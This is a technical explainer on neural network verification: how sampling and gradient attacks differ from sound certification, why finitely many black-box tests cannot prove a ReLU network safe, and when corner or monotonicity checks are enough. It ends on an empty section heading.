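# Sampling before certification: what tests can and cannot show about the safety of a neural network

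## Testing points and certifying a region

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set. Engineers have traditionally checked networks by running them on many inputs and looking at the outputs. In their introductory survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a big sample can still fail elsewhere. A proof covers every input in the set, but it usually takes far more computing time than a test, and for some networks the attempt ends without an answer. Many verification programs therefore run tests first and attempt a proof only if the tests find no failures.

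### The problem

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, state the task in a form common in the literature. Take a region $C$ of possible inputs and a safety margin $h(x)$, a single number computed from the network's output at $x$ that is positive when the output is acceptable. The task is to prove

$$h(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in C.$$

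A point of $C$ where $h(x)$ is zero or below is a counterexample.

Most research uses image classifiers as the test case. Such a network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If $c$ is the correct class and $f_i(x)$ the score of class $i$, the margin is

$$h(x) = \min_{i \neq c}\,\big(f_c(x) - f_i(x)\big),$$

the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. The region is a small box around one image $x_0$: every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a common choice, each colour value can move by 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A proof that $h$ is positive on the box means that no alteration of that size, however cleverly chosen, changes the label.

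The region can also be a set of networks. Retraining a model on new data can ruin its performance on an earlier task. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a range around each current weight such that every combination of weights within those ranges still meets an accuracy requirement on the old task. They can then move any later update back inside the box formed by these ranges without re-testing. Here $x$ is a list of weights, and $h(x)$ is the accuracy those weights give minus the accuracy required (their condition also allows $h(x) = 0$).

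In this second case, accuracy is defined over a whole population of data, but the researchers can measure it only on a held-out sample of $N$ examples. They allow for the difference by using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, and requiring the worst error rate on the sample to be below the limit by at least $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 10,000 examples and a 1% chance, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The certificate is then proven for all the weights, but it holds for the whole population of data only with probability at least $1-\beta$.

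### One bad point or infinitely many good ones

One point is enough to show that a region is unsafe, because anyone can run the network on that point and check that the margin is not positive. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, settle disputes this way. When one tool calls a region safe and another calls it unsafe, the second must provide its counterexample, and the organisers run that input through a fixed reference copy of the network (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026 they stopped accepting inputs that lay slightly outside the region, because widening the region even a little can turn a safe problem into an unsafe one.

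Safety is a claim about infinitely many points, and passing tests at some of them does not prove it, because a nonlinear network's output can fall below zero between any two tested points. A digital computer can represent only finitely many points, but that is still far too many to test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so a grid with only two settings for each would have $2^{3072}$ points, a number with 925 digits.

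### ReLU networks, sampling and attacks

Much of the work on verification concerns ReLU networks. A network of this kind passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone:

$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0).$$

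Every unit is thus either off or passes its value through unchanged, and the network's function is made of flat pieces joined at kinks where units switch. The standard small examples are the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 units in six layers.

Sampling means evaluating such a network at finitely many points of the region. A grid with ten values per input needs only 100,000 evaluations for an ACAS Xu network, but 10^3072 for the image above. Random sampling lets the tester choose the number of points, though in 3,072 dimensions any feasible number covers the region very sparsely.

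An attack does better by using the slope of the margin. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the region, works out for each input value whether raising or lowering it would reduce $h$, and moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the step has left the region, the attack moves the point back to the nearest place inside, which for a box just means clipping each value to its permitted range. Then it repeats. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule for a loss that the attacker wants to increase; for a margin that the attacker wants to decrease, it becomes

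$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_C\big(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla h(x^t))\big),$$

with $\Pi_C$ standing for the move back into $C$.

PGD can end in a shallow dip while a deeper one lies elsewhere, so attackers run it from many random starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues used 100,000 starting points per example. With more ordinary settings, PGD does miss some changes that alter the label. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, found no such change. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

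### Three verdicts, and what makes them trustworthy

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the margin is positive on the whole region. It can return one of three verdicts: proved, refuted or undecided. A verifier that runs out of time leaves the question undecided. Liu and colleagues call the three verdicts "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Competition tools write "unsat" for proved and "sat" for refuted because the input file describes a counterexample, and "unsat" means that nothing satisfies that description.

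*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it reports every true property as proved. Soundness and completeness are not very useful alone, because a program that always returns "undecided" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete.

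If an attack reports a counterexample, the report is sound, meaning the region really is unsafe. The attack is not a complete way of finding unsafe regions, because it can miss a counterexample that exists, as PGD did with the eight. If it finds none, the region may be safe or unsafe.

An attack can be programmed to answer "proved" whenever it finds no counterexample. Szász and colleagues observe that such a program is complete by their definition. It is always right on a safe region, because there is no counterexample to find. It is also unsound, because it gives the same answer on every unsafe region where the search fails. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness, which requires that the solver never answer "unknown" and answer "violated" only when that is true. Under their definitions, the correctness of a reported counterexample is part of completeness, and soundness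 concerns only the verdict "holds".

Even a sound verifier proves something only about the network it analyses, which is usually an ideal one that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds, and the results depend on the precision used. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and these networks fooled every verifier they tried. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. To catch them, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

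### How a verifier covers every point at once

The basic technique, bound propagation, computes lower and upper limits for each layer that hold for every point in the region. Suppose the input $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and a single unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. The method in Gowal and colleagues represents the interval by its midpoint, 0.5, and its radius, 0.5. The midpoint goes through the linear step and becomes $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The radius is multiplied by the absolute value of the weight and becomes 1. So $2x - 1$ lies between $-1$ and 1. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to these two limits gives the limits on the unit's output, 0 and 1. If the safety margin is 1.5 minus that output, it is at least 0.5 for every $x$ in the interval, which proves that the whole interval is safe.

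For a full network, the arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The same method handles a box of weights, using intervals for the weights instead of the inputs. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, this takes no more computation than four ordinary runs.

The limits are always valid but can be loose, because interval arithmetic treats the units of a layer as varying independently even though they all depend on the same input. A positive lower limit on $h$ therefore proves safety. If the lower limit is negative, the property may well be true, but the verifier cannot show whether it is. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, calls this a "don't know" state.

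Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. They enclose each ReLU between one line above and one below, then substitute these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until they have a single linear function of the input that lies below $h$ everywhere in $C$. The minimum of a linear function $a \cdot x + b$ on a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is $a \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j|$. If this minimum is positive, the region is safe.

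When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem, which is called branch and bound. In the example above, one half has $2x - 1 \le 0$, where the unit outputs zero, and the other has $2x - 1 \ge 0$, where it outputs $2x - 1$. The unit needs no approximation in either half. In the loop Shi and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a pool of unresolved parts. It takes one out, splits it at some unit, and bounds the two pieces. It then discards any piece with a positive lower bound and returns the rest to the pool. If the pool empties, the region is proved safe. If time runs out first, the region stays undecided.

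Given unlimited time, branch and bound can settle any ReLU network, but the number of parts can double with every split. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. Verifiers can also run out of time on much smaller problems. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 image-robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, even though the networks had undergone training meant to make them certifiable.

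### Testing first, proving second

The two-stage procedure starts with sampling or an attack, which takes less computation than verification, to look for a counterexample. Only regions where none is found go to the verifier. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) argues for this order based on tests with the 45 ACAS Xu networks, where its search identified unsafe cases orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers of the time. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses the same order. It simulates a fixed number of samples, and if all are safe, it computes an enclosure of the network's possible outputs, coarsely at first and then more tightly, until it has a proof or runs out of time.

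| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| Sampling or attack finds a point with $h(x) \le 0$ | The region is unsafe; no proof attempt is needed |
| Sampling or attack finds no such point | No verdict; the region goes to the verifier |
| Verifier shows that $h$ is above zero on all of $C$ | The region is safe, provided the verifier is sound |
| Verifier produces a point with $h(x) \le 0$ | The region is unsafe |
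| Verifier's bounds stay inconclusive, or time runs out | Undecided |

Kaulen also entered a deliberately minimal version of the procedure, called SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition. It runs PGD, then bound propagation without splitting, and then stops. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 refutations and 544 proofs on the 3,373 problems of the main track, against 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple therefore produced 85% as many refutations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is rough, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers marked 14 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. It still suggests that the extra effort of a modern verifier goes mainly into proofs.

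Another entrant, SobolBox, used testing alone to declare regions free of violations. It spreads sample points evenly over the region, refines the most extreme ones by optimisation, and answers "unsat" if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted two incorrect results against it, but that count may be too low, because they could mark a false "unsat" as wrong only if another tool had produced a valid counterexample.

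## Why finitely many tests cannot prove a nonlinear region safe

SobolBox can be wrong about a region no matter how evenly it spreads its samples, because a ReLU network's output can fall below zero between them. Three ReLU units are enough to build an example.

### A pocket between two grid points

Let the region be the interval from 0 to 1, and let

$$t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.505) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.509),$$

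$$h(x) = 1 - 500\,t(x).$$

The function $t$ is shaped like a tent. Below 0.501 all three units are off and $t$ is zero. Between 0.501 and 0.505 only the first unit is on, and $t$ climbs with slope 1 to a height of 0.004. At 0.505 the second unit comes on with weight $-2$, which changes the slope to $-1$ and brings $t$ back to zero at 0.509. The third unit then comes on, the slopes 1, $-2$ and 1 cancel, and $t$ stays at zero up to $x = 1$.

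The safety margin is therefore 1 everywhere outside the tent. Inside, it falls to 0 at 0.503, reaches $-1$ at 0.505 and climbs back to 0 at 0.507. Every point from 0.503 to 0.507 is a counterexample.

Suppose a tester checks the network at the 101 grid points 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The two points nearest the tent, 0.50 and 0.51, lie outside it. All 101 tests return exactly 1, so the tester sees no falling margin that might prompt a closer look. Random points do better here. The pocket takes up 0.4% of the interval, so one uniform random point misses it with probability 0.996, and a thousand independent points all miss it with probability $0.996^{1000}$, about 1.8%.

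A grid with a spacing of 0.001 would catch this pocket, since five of its points fall inside. But it would miss a tent ten times narrower, running from 0.5051 to 0.5059, with the factor raised from 500 to 5,000 to keep the depth the same. Whatever the spacing, some tent fits between two neighbouring points. A narrower tent of the same depth needs steeper sides, so a known Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the margin can change) would help the tester.

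### Ten inputs

With more inputs, a pocket can be nearly impossible to hit without being steep or narrow. Take the cube in which each of ten inputs runs from 0 to 1, and let

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} |x_i - 0.5|, \qquad h(x) = 1 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - s).$$

This is also a small ReLU network. Each absolute value is the sum of two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x_i)$, so the network has 20 units in its first layer and one in its second. Moving a single input changes the margin at a rate of at most 4, compared with 500 in the first example.

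The margin is $-1$ at the centre of the cube and rises to zero where $s = 0.25$. Along any axis through the centre, the pocket extends from 0.25 to 0.75, half the width of the cube. But a point lies in the pocket only if the distances of its ten coordinates from 0.5 add up to no more than 0.25, and for a random point they add up to 2.5 on average. In $n$ dimensions, the region where these distances add up to at most $r$ has volume $(2r)^n/n!$. For the pocket, this is $0.5^{10}/10!$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$ of the cube. The probability that a billion random points all miss it is about 76%.

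Grids can fail too. A grid that gives each input the ten evenly spaced values $0, 1/9, 2/9, \ldots, 1$ has ten billion points. The values closest to 0.5 are still 1/18 away from it, so $s$ is at least 10/18 at every grid point, the margin there is 1, and all ten billion tests pass. A grid with eleven values per input contains the centre of the cube and so finds the pocket. But if the pocket's centre were at 0.45 on every axis, the margin would be 1 at all 26 billion points of the eleven-value grid.

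### Why a gradient attack gets no signal

PGD moves only where the margin has a slope. Where $s$ is above 0.5, the last unit of the ten-input network is off and the margin is flat. The update rule uses the sign of each slope, which is zero here, so an attack that starts in this region is still at its starting point after 200 steps and returns a margin of 1.

The attack succeeds if it starts where $s$ is below 0.5. There the slope for each input is $+4$ or $-4$, depending on which side of 0.5 the input lies, and small steps move all ten inputs towards the centre together. This region is 1,024 times as large as the pocket, so an attack from a random start is much more likely to find the pocket than a random sample is. But the region fills only $1/10!$ of the cube, or one part in 3,628,800. With 100,000 random starts, as many as Madry and colleagues used per example, the chance that at least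 one lands there is about 2.7%.

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Madry and colleagues argued that PGD reliably comes close to the worst case, because runs from many random starts ended at similarly high losses. That is reasonable evidence about the networks they studied, but agreement between runs cannot prove that PGD comes close on every network. On the ten-input network, nearly all runs would agree on a margin of 1 and miss the worst case.

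Attacks can lose their signal on trained networks too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses the term gradient masking for networks whose slopes do not point usefully towards the nearest counterexample. One cause is an output so saturated that the computed loss and its slopes are zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a case in a trained ResNet-20 image classifier. The researchers let their attacks change every pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, so any image was allowed and an attack should always succeed. One iterative attack still failed on 16% of the images, and the researchers attributed this to gradient masking under the standard training loss. The experiment shows that an attack can stall even when counterexamples are plentiful, but it does not show that the network had narrow pockets of them.

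### The general argument

Both examples depend on where the tester happened to look. A tester who suspected a pocket near 0.505 would have found it. The general argument shows that no choice of test points avoids the problem, provided that three things are true:

- The tester learns about the network only by running it on inputs and reading the outputs.
- The tester stops after finitely many runs.
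- The class of networks that the tester might be facing allows narrow bumps anywhere. For any safe network in the class and any finite set of points, the class also contains an unsafe network that gives the same outputs at those points.

Suppose that a deterministic tester runs a safe network on the inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and answers "proved". We can alter the network by adding a tent in a part of the region that contains none of these inputs, deep enough to push the margin below zero. When the tester runs the altered network, it starts with the same input, because it has not yet seen any outputs. The tent is zero at that input, so the output is also the same. Even if the tester uses earlier outputs to choose later inputs, it will therefore make the same choices and see the same outputs throughout. It must then answer "proved" again, although the region is now unsafe.

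A tester of this kind is therefore unsound if it ever returns "proved". A sound tester must return "undecided" for every safe network in the class, no matter how many runs it makes. It can still report any counterexample it finds.

The argument extends to gradient attacks, even though they use the weights to compute slopes. If the tent stays a small distance away from every visited point, it changes neither the outputs nor the slopes there.

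The argument shows that a network's test record and membership of the class are not enough to infer that it is safe. It does not show that a network that passed its tests is likely to be unsafe. Nor does it show that a single unsafe network could pass every tester's tests, because it constructs the unsafe network after the tester's questions are chosen, to fit those questions.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) applies the same reasoning outside neural networks, to a controlled system whose behaviour is partly unknown and has to be learned from a few measurements. Adding or subtracting a bump of height $a$ in the unknown part, away from all the measurements, gives two versions of the system that fit the data equally well but reach different end states. A guaranteed range for the end state has to contain both, so its width grows with $a$. If nothing limits $a$, no finite range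 is valid, and a sound certifier has to abstain.

### What *Certified Mechanistic Edits* proves

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, turn the argument into theorems about removing unwanted skills from a model. Researchers sometimes try to make a model safer by switching off the neurons behind such a skill, and then test whether the skill is gone. They count skill A as removed from a box of inputs if the edited network's output for A is zero or below at every point in the box. The safety margin is therefore the negative of that output, though here a margin of exactly zero also counts as safe.

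Their Proposition 3 states that for any fixed, finite set of test points, any box with some width in its first input, and any small fraction $\delta$, there is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and a set of neurons to switch off, for which the tests miss a surviving skill. The original network meets the full specification for its skills. The edited network passes every test for the removal of skill A, yet A survives in a part of the box whose volume is above zero and less than $\delta$ of the whole. The edited network also keeps a second skill, B, everywhere it should, so even a proof about B would succeed.

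The construction again uses the three-unit tent. Finitely many test points have finitely many first coordinates, so the tent can be placed in a gap between two of them. Subtracting a constant equal to half the tent's height then makes the output negative at every test point and positive in the middle half of the gap. Before the edit, nobody would notice the tent, because it lies where the network's main pathway already gives a clearly positive output. Since the tent depends only on the first input, the positive region that survives the edit is a thin slab across the whole box.

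A corollary covers testers that choose each input based on earlier outputs. If a deterministic tester with finitely many queries approves any network that has really lost the skill, it also approves one that keeps the skill on a set of positive volume. The proof replays the tester's queries as described above. A second corollary covers random points. A test that uses $m$ independent uniform draws from the box wrongly approves the constructed network with probability at least $(1-\delta)^m$. For a million draws and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, this probability is at least 99%.

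Uddin and colleagues' results do not cover testers that are both randomised and adaptive, or any method that reads the weights. They ask readers to read informal versions of the claim as "no finite deterministic black-box behavioral test".

### Testers that use chance

Randomised adaptive testers have the same limitation, but the conclusion becomes probabilistic. We can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 125 slots, each 0.008 wide, and construct 125 unsafe networks, each with the tent from the first example in a different slot. Suppose a tester tests at most 25 inputs per run on the safe network $h(x) = 1$. Each input falls inside at most one slot, so every run leaves at least 100 slots untested. Some slot is therefore tested in at most 20% of runs.

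If the tent is in that slot, the tester behaves exactly as it did on the safe network until it touches the tent. So if it approved the safe network with probability $p$, it approves the unsafe one with probability at least $p - 0.2$. With $m$ questions and $N$ slots, this lower bound is $p - m/N$, and $N can be arbitrarily large because tents can be arbitrarily narrow. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a related bound for an unsafe set that fills a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs and has a random location. The probability that $m$ queries hit this set is at most $m\varepsilon$, however the tester adapts them.

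Random sampling can provide a statistical guarantee. If testers assume that unsafe sets are never smaller than a given size, they can calculate how many random points they need to find one with high probability. The guarantee depends on the assumed size.

### Digital inputs are finite in number

A tester can try every value of a single 32-bit input, which has $2^{32}$ possible bit patterns, about 4.3 billion. The developers of the programming language Rust have a test that goes through all of them, and they note in the code that it takes about an hour. If a safety margin depends only on one such input and is quick to compute, checking it at every value in the region can prove the region safe, because no input is left untested.

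Ten such inputs have $2^{320}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{96}$. Testing them all at the same rate would take about $5 \times 10^{86}$ hours. According to the note in the Rust code, the test is already infeasible for a single number of more than 32 bits.

Engineers can also change the system so that fewer inputs are possible. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, so the networks receive only inputs from a finite list. Running the networks on every entry in the list then proves the property, and the list's length limits how much computation this takes. Because this method runs the real program, it avoids the rounding errors that can make a verifier's result wrong.

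To see why the method works, suppose that the system in the first example rounds $x$ to two decimal places before running the network, so 0.503 becomes 0.50 and 0.507 becomes 0.51. The pocket is still in the network, but no input can reach it. The 101 grid tests therefore prove the system safe, but only when it rounds its inputs.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea to whole encounters between aircraft. Its method rounds the state of the encounter and works backwards from collisions, which reduces the number of cases to check. The approach requires few inputs, or inputs that engineers can round coarsely without harming the system's performance.

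### Limits on the weights

The tent in the first example needs a factor of 500, and narrower tents need larger ones. Limiting the size of the weights therefore rules out some narrow pockets but not all, because the effects of the layers multiply, and a deep network can produce a very steep slope from modest weights.

In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) ask how many samples an algorithm needs to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network to within a given error at every input, which is a harder task than certification. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and no weight larger than 2, an error of at most 1/1024 requires at least $10^{160}$ samples.

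The core of the proof also applies to certification, although that figure is not a lower bound on the number of samples needed to certify a network. Berner and colleagues show that their class of networks contains small bumps centred at any point. They prove that, for any $m$ sample points, at least half of the bumps on a fine enough grid are zero at all those points. No algorithm can distinguish these bumps from the zero function using those samples. To make this a certification problem, we can subtract one of these bumps from a constant margin smaller than the bump's height. The resulting function is unsafe, but it has the same values at the sample points as the constant, which is safe everywhere. The result also covers adaptive and randomised algorithms.

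They also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. Limiting the weights limits the network's slope, so a finite number of samples can determine the network to the required accuracy, which is impossible without the limit. But that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for most networks nobody could run that many tests.

For some other classes of function, finitely many samples can rule out bumps between them. Berner and colleagues point out that $m$ samples determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$. Some networks also have a structure that makes a few well-chosen points sufficient.

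### Do trained networks contain pockets?

The general argument depends on a kind of network that is possible within a given class but that training might never produce. There is also some evidence that typical failures are easy to find. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies networks with random weights and fixed depth, whose layers do not widen too quickly. It proves that a very small change to the input is enough to alter the output, and that a single gradient step finds such a change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a geometric explanation, in which most correctly classified points come to lie close to misclassified ones as the input dimension grows. If most failures are like this, an attack that finds nothing is fairly good evidence of safety.

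Passing the tests is still only evidence of safety, because trained networks do sometimes contain small regions that the tests miss. Uddin and colleagues trained 80 small models for each number of inputs from two to five, and searched for edits that were meant to remove a skill and passed all their tests even though the skill survived. They found none among the models with two or three inputs, and three among the 160 with four or five. Each of the three passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random points, as well as checks on the skill that was supposed to remain, but an exact solver then found an input on which the removed skill still worked. Two million further random points hit none of the surviving regions, which puts their size below about 1.5 millionths of the input space with 95% confidence. A thousand random points would find a region that small at most 0.15% of the time.

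A trained network can also be accurate on average but badly wrong in small areas. Berner and colleagues trained one to copy a wavy curve from 1,000 random samples. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as big.

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), a control engineering paper, trains networks to estimate the starting states from which a controller brings a system safely to its target. Training ends with a test for counterexamples, and a separate check draws a million random states. Whenever such a check finds an unsafe state inside a network's estimate, a theorem in the paper implies that the final test missed counterexamples. Both tests also examine each simulated path only at time steps of 0.025, so they could miss a brief crossing into the forbidden set.

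Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found trouble between test conditions in networks that steer a simulated car. They blended a clear image with a foggy or low-sun image of the same scene, using a strength $s$ that ran from 0 for clear to 1 for the full condition. They then calculated the lasting steering error as a fraction of the amount the lane allows. For the network trained only in clear weather, on a main road, the results were:

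| Condition | Error at full strength | Largest error at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at $s = 0.41$ |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at $s = 0.60$ |

If the researchers had calculated only at the two ends, both conditions would have passed. But the car left its lane in both conditions when they drove it at full strength, so an ordinary driving test would have rejected this network. They did not drive it at intermediate strengths. A modest grid of strengths might have found the same errors, so the danger here lay between tested points rather than in a pocket too small to sample.

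These examples come mostly from small networks, and none of them shows how common pockets are in the large models in everyday use. Still, they show that a tester cannot assume training leaves no pockets.

### Reading the weights

In the first example, however, a tester who can read the weights can work out that the margin can bend only at 0.501, 0.505 and 0.509. Between bends the margin is a straight line, so its lowest value on the interval must occur at a bend or at an end. Running the network on those five points therefore shows whether the whole interval is safe. The tester needs the weights to prove that these five runs are enough.

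Bound propagation can bound the margin without finding the bends. For the ten-input network, the interval method shows that $s$ is at least 0, so the last unit's output is at most 0.5 and the margin is at least $-1$, which happens to be the exact minimum. On the three-unit network, the method gives a much looser lower bound of $-494$, when the true minimum is $-1$, because it treats the three units as independent. Both bounds are below zero, so the verifier cannot prove either network safe. A billion random tests of the ten-input network would more likely than not have found no failures.

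The general argument does not apply to such a verifier, because adding a tent changes the weights, and the verifier reads them. Uddin and colleagues' solver works from the exact weights, and it found the surviving skill in a constructed network that had passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points. Computing time is still the obstacle for these methods. The exact solver in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* ran out of time on transformers only 12 to 16 units wide.

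## When corners, boundaries and endpoints are enough

The general argument against finite testing assumes a class of networks that allows narrow bumps anywhere. An affine, concave or monotone safety margin cannot have such bumps, so a tester who knows that the margin has one of these shapes can prove a whole region safe with a few well-chosen runs.

### Affine and concave margins

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose that $h$ is affine and the region is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a box. Every point $x$ of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners $v_1, \ldots, v_K$, with weights $\lambda_k$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Therefore

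$$h(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, h(v_k) \;\ge\; \min_k h(v_k).$$

An average cannot be lower than the lowest number that goes into it, so the minimum of $h$ lies at a corner. If all the corners are safe, the whole polytope is safe.

The same conclusion holds for a concave function, whose graph never drops below the straight line between two of its points, because the equals sign above becomes $\ge$. For a convex function it becomes $\le$, so safe corners don't prove that the points between them are safe. For example, $(x-0.5)^2 - 0.1$ is 0.15 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 but $-0.1$ in the middle.

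A linear image classifier has a concave margin, because the correct class's lead over each rival is affine and the smallest of several affine functions is concave. A box in 3,072 pixel values has $2^{3072}$ corners, but the tester needs only one per rival. The lead over a given rival is lowest at the corner where every pixel value with a positive weight in that lead is at its lowest allowed value and every one with a negative weight is at its highest. With ten classes there are nine rivals, so testing nine corners shows whether any image in the box is misclassified. A tester who cannot read the weights but knows that the scores are affine can work out the weights from 3,073 runs, one on a base image and one with each pixel value changed in turn.

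### Monotone margins

If raising any single input never lowers $h$, then $h$ is lowest where every input is lowest, so one run at that corner is enough to check the whole box. If raising some of the inputs never increases $h$, the tester sets those inputs to their highest values instead.

Most margins rise in some places and fall in others, but many can be written as a difference $h = p - q$ of two functions that never decrease. On a box with lowest corner $l$ and highest corner $u$, the margin then lies between $p(l) - q(u)$ and $p(u) - q(l)$. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) presents an architecture for functions of this general kind, called mixed-monotone, in which two ordinary runs of the network give guaranteed limits on its output.

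These limits can be loose. The paper includes a proof that the narrowest range obtainable from such a difference is as wide as the function's total variation, which for a single input is the sum of its rises and falls. The margin in the one-dimensional pocket example falls by 2 and rises by 2, so the narrowest range has width 4 and runs from $-1$ to 3, although the margin never exceeds 1. The lower limit is exact here, but a second pocket of the same depth elsewhere in the interval would lower this limit to $-3$ and leave the true minimum at $-1$.

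### Certificates for monotone systems

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use corner checks to certify systems that change step by step, such as traffic on a road network. They can run a simulator of the system but do not know its equations. The neural network here is the certificate of the system's safety.

The certificate is a function $B$ of the system's state, with a threshold $\delta$. It must be at most $\delta$ at every starting state and above $\delta$ at every unsafe state. If $B$ is at most $\delta$ now, it must also be at most $\delta$ after the next step. A system with such a certificate can never reach an unsafe state.

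The method requires two conditions. First, the system must be monotone, meaning that if one state is at least as high as another in every coordinate, the same is true of their successors. Second, raising any coordinate of an unsafe state must leave it unsafe, as it does when the danger is too many cars on a stretch of road. Alavi and colleagues prove that under these conditions a system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate, so they only need to search monotone functions.

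They cover the state space with finitely many boxes and check only corners. Write $f$ for one step of the system, and leave out disturbances for simplicity. In a box with lowest corner $l$ and highest corner $u$, the check on the step is

$$\text{if } B(l) \le \delta, \text{ then } B(f(u)) \le \delta.$$

This covers every state $x$ in the box. If $B(x) \le \delta$, then $B(l) \le \delta$ because $l$ is no higher than $x$, so the check requires $B(f(u)) \le \delta$. Since $x$ is no higher than $u$, $f(x)$ is no higher than $f(u)$, which gives $B(f(x)) \le B(f(u)) \le \delta$.

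The researchers build monotonicity into the network and train it until its loss is exactly zero, which happens only when all the corner checks pass. Training may never get there, and then they have no certificate. To make success more likely, they can also let the condition on the step look at $K$ consecutive states instead of one. Their query counts are small for systems of this size:

| System | State variables $n$ | $K$ | Simulator queries |
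|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 2 | 107 |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 |
| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 |

Every count in the table equals $n + 3K + 1$. This fits their theorem that the number of queries grows only linearly with $n$, provided the number of boxes does not grow with $n$. They estimate that a competing method based on Lipschitz constants would need on the order of $2^n$ samples or more.

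The number of boxes can still be large. On a traffic example with only two state variables and $K = 1$, the original four boxes were too coarse, and the method succeeded only after refining them into 103,000. More fundamentally, Alavi and colleagues assume monotonicity, typically from knowledge of the physics, without testing it. If a simulator had a narrow bump that broke monotonicity between the queried states, the queries would return the same results and the certificate could be wrong.

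### When the boundary is enough

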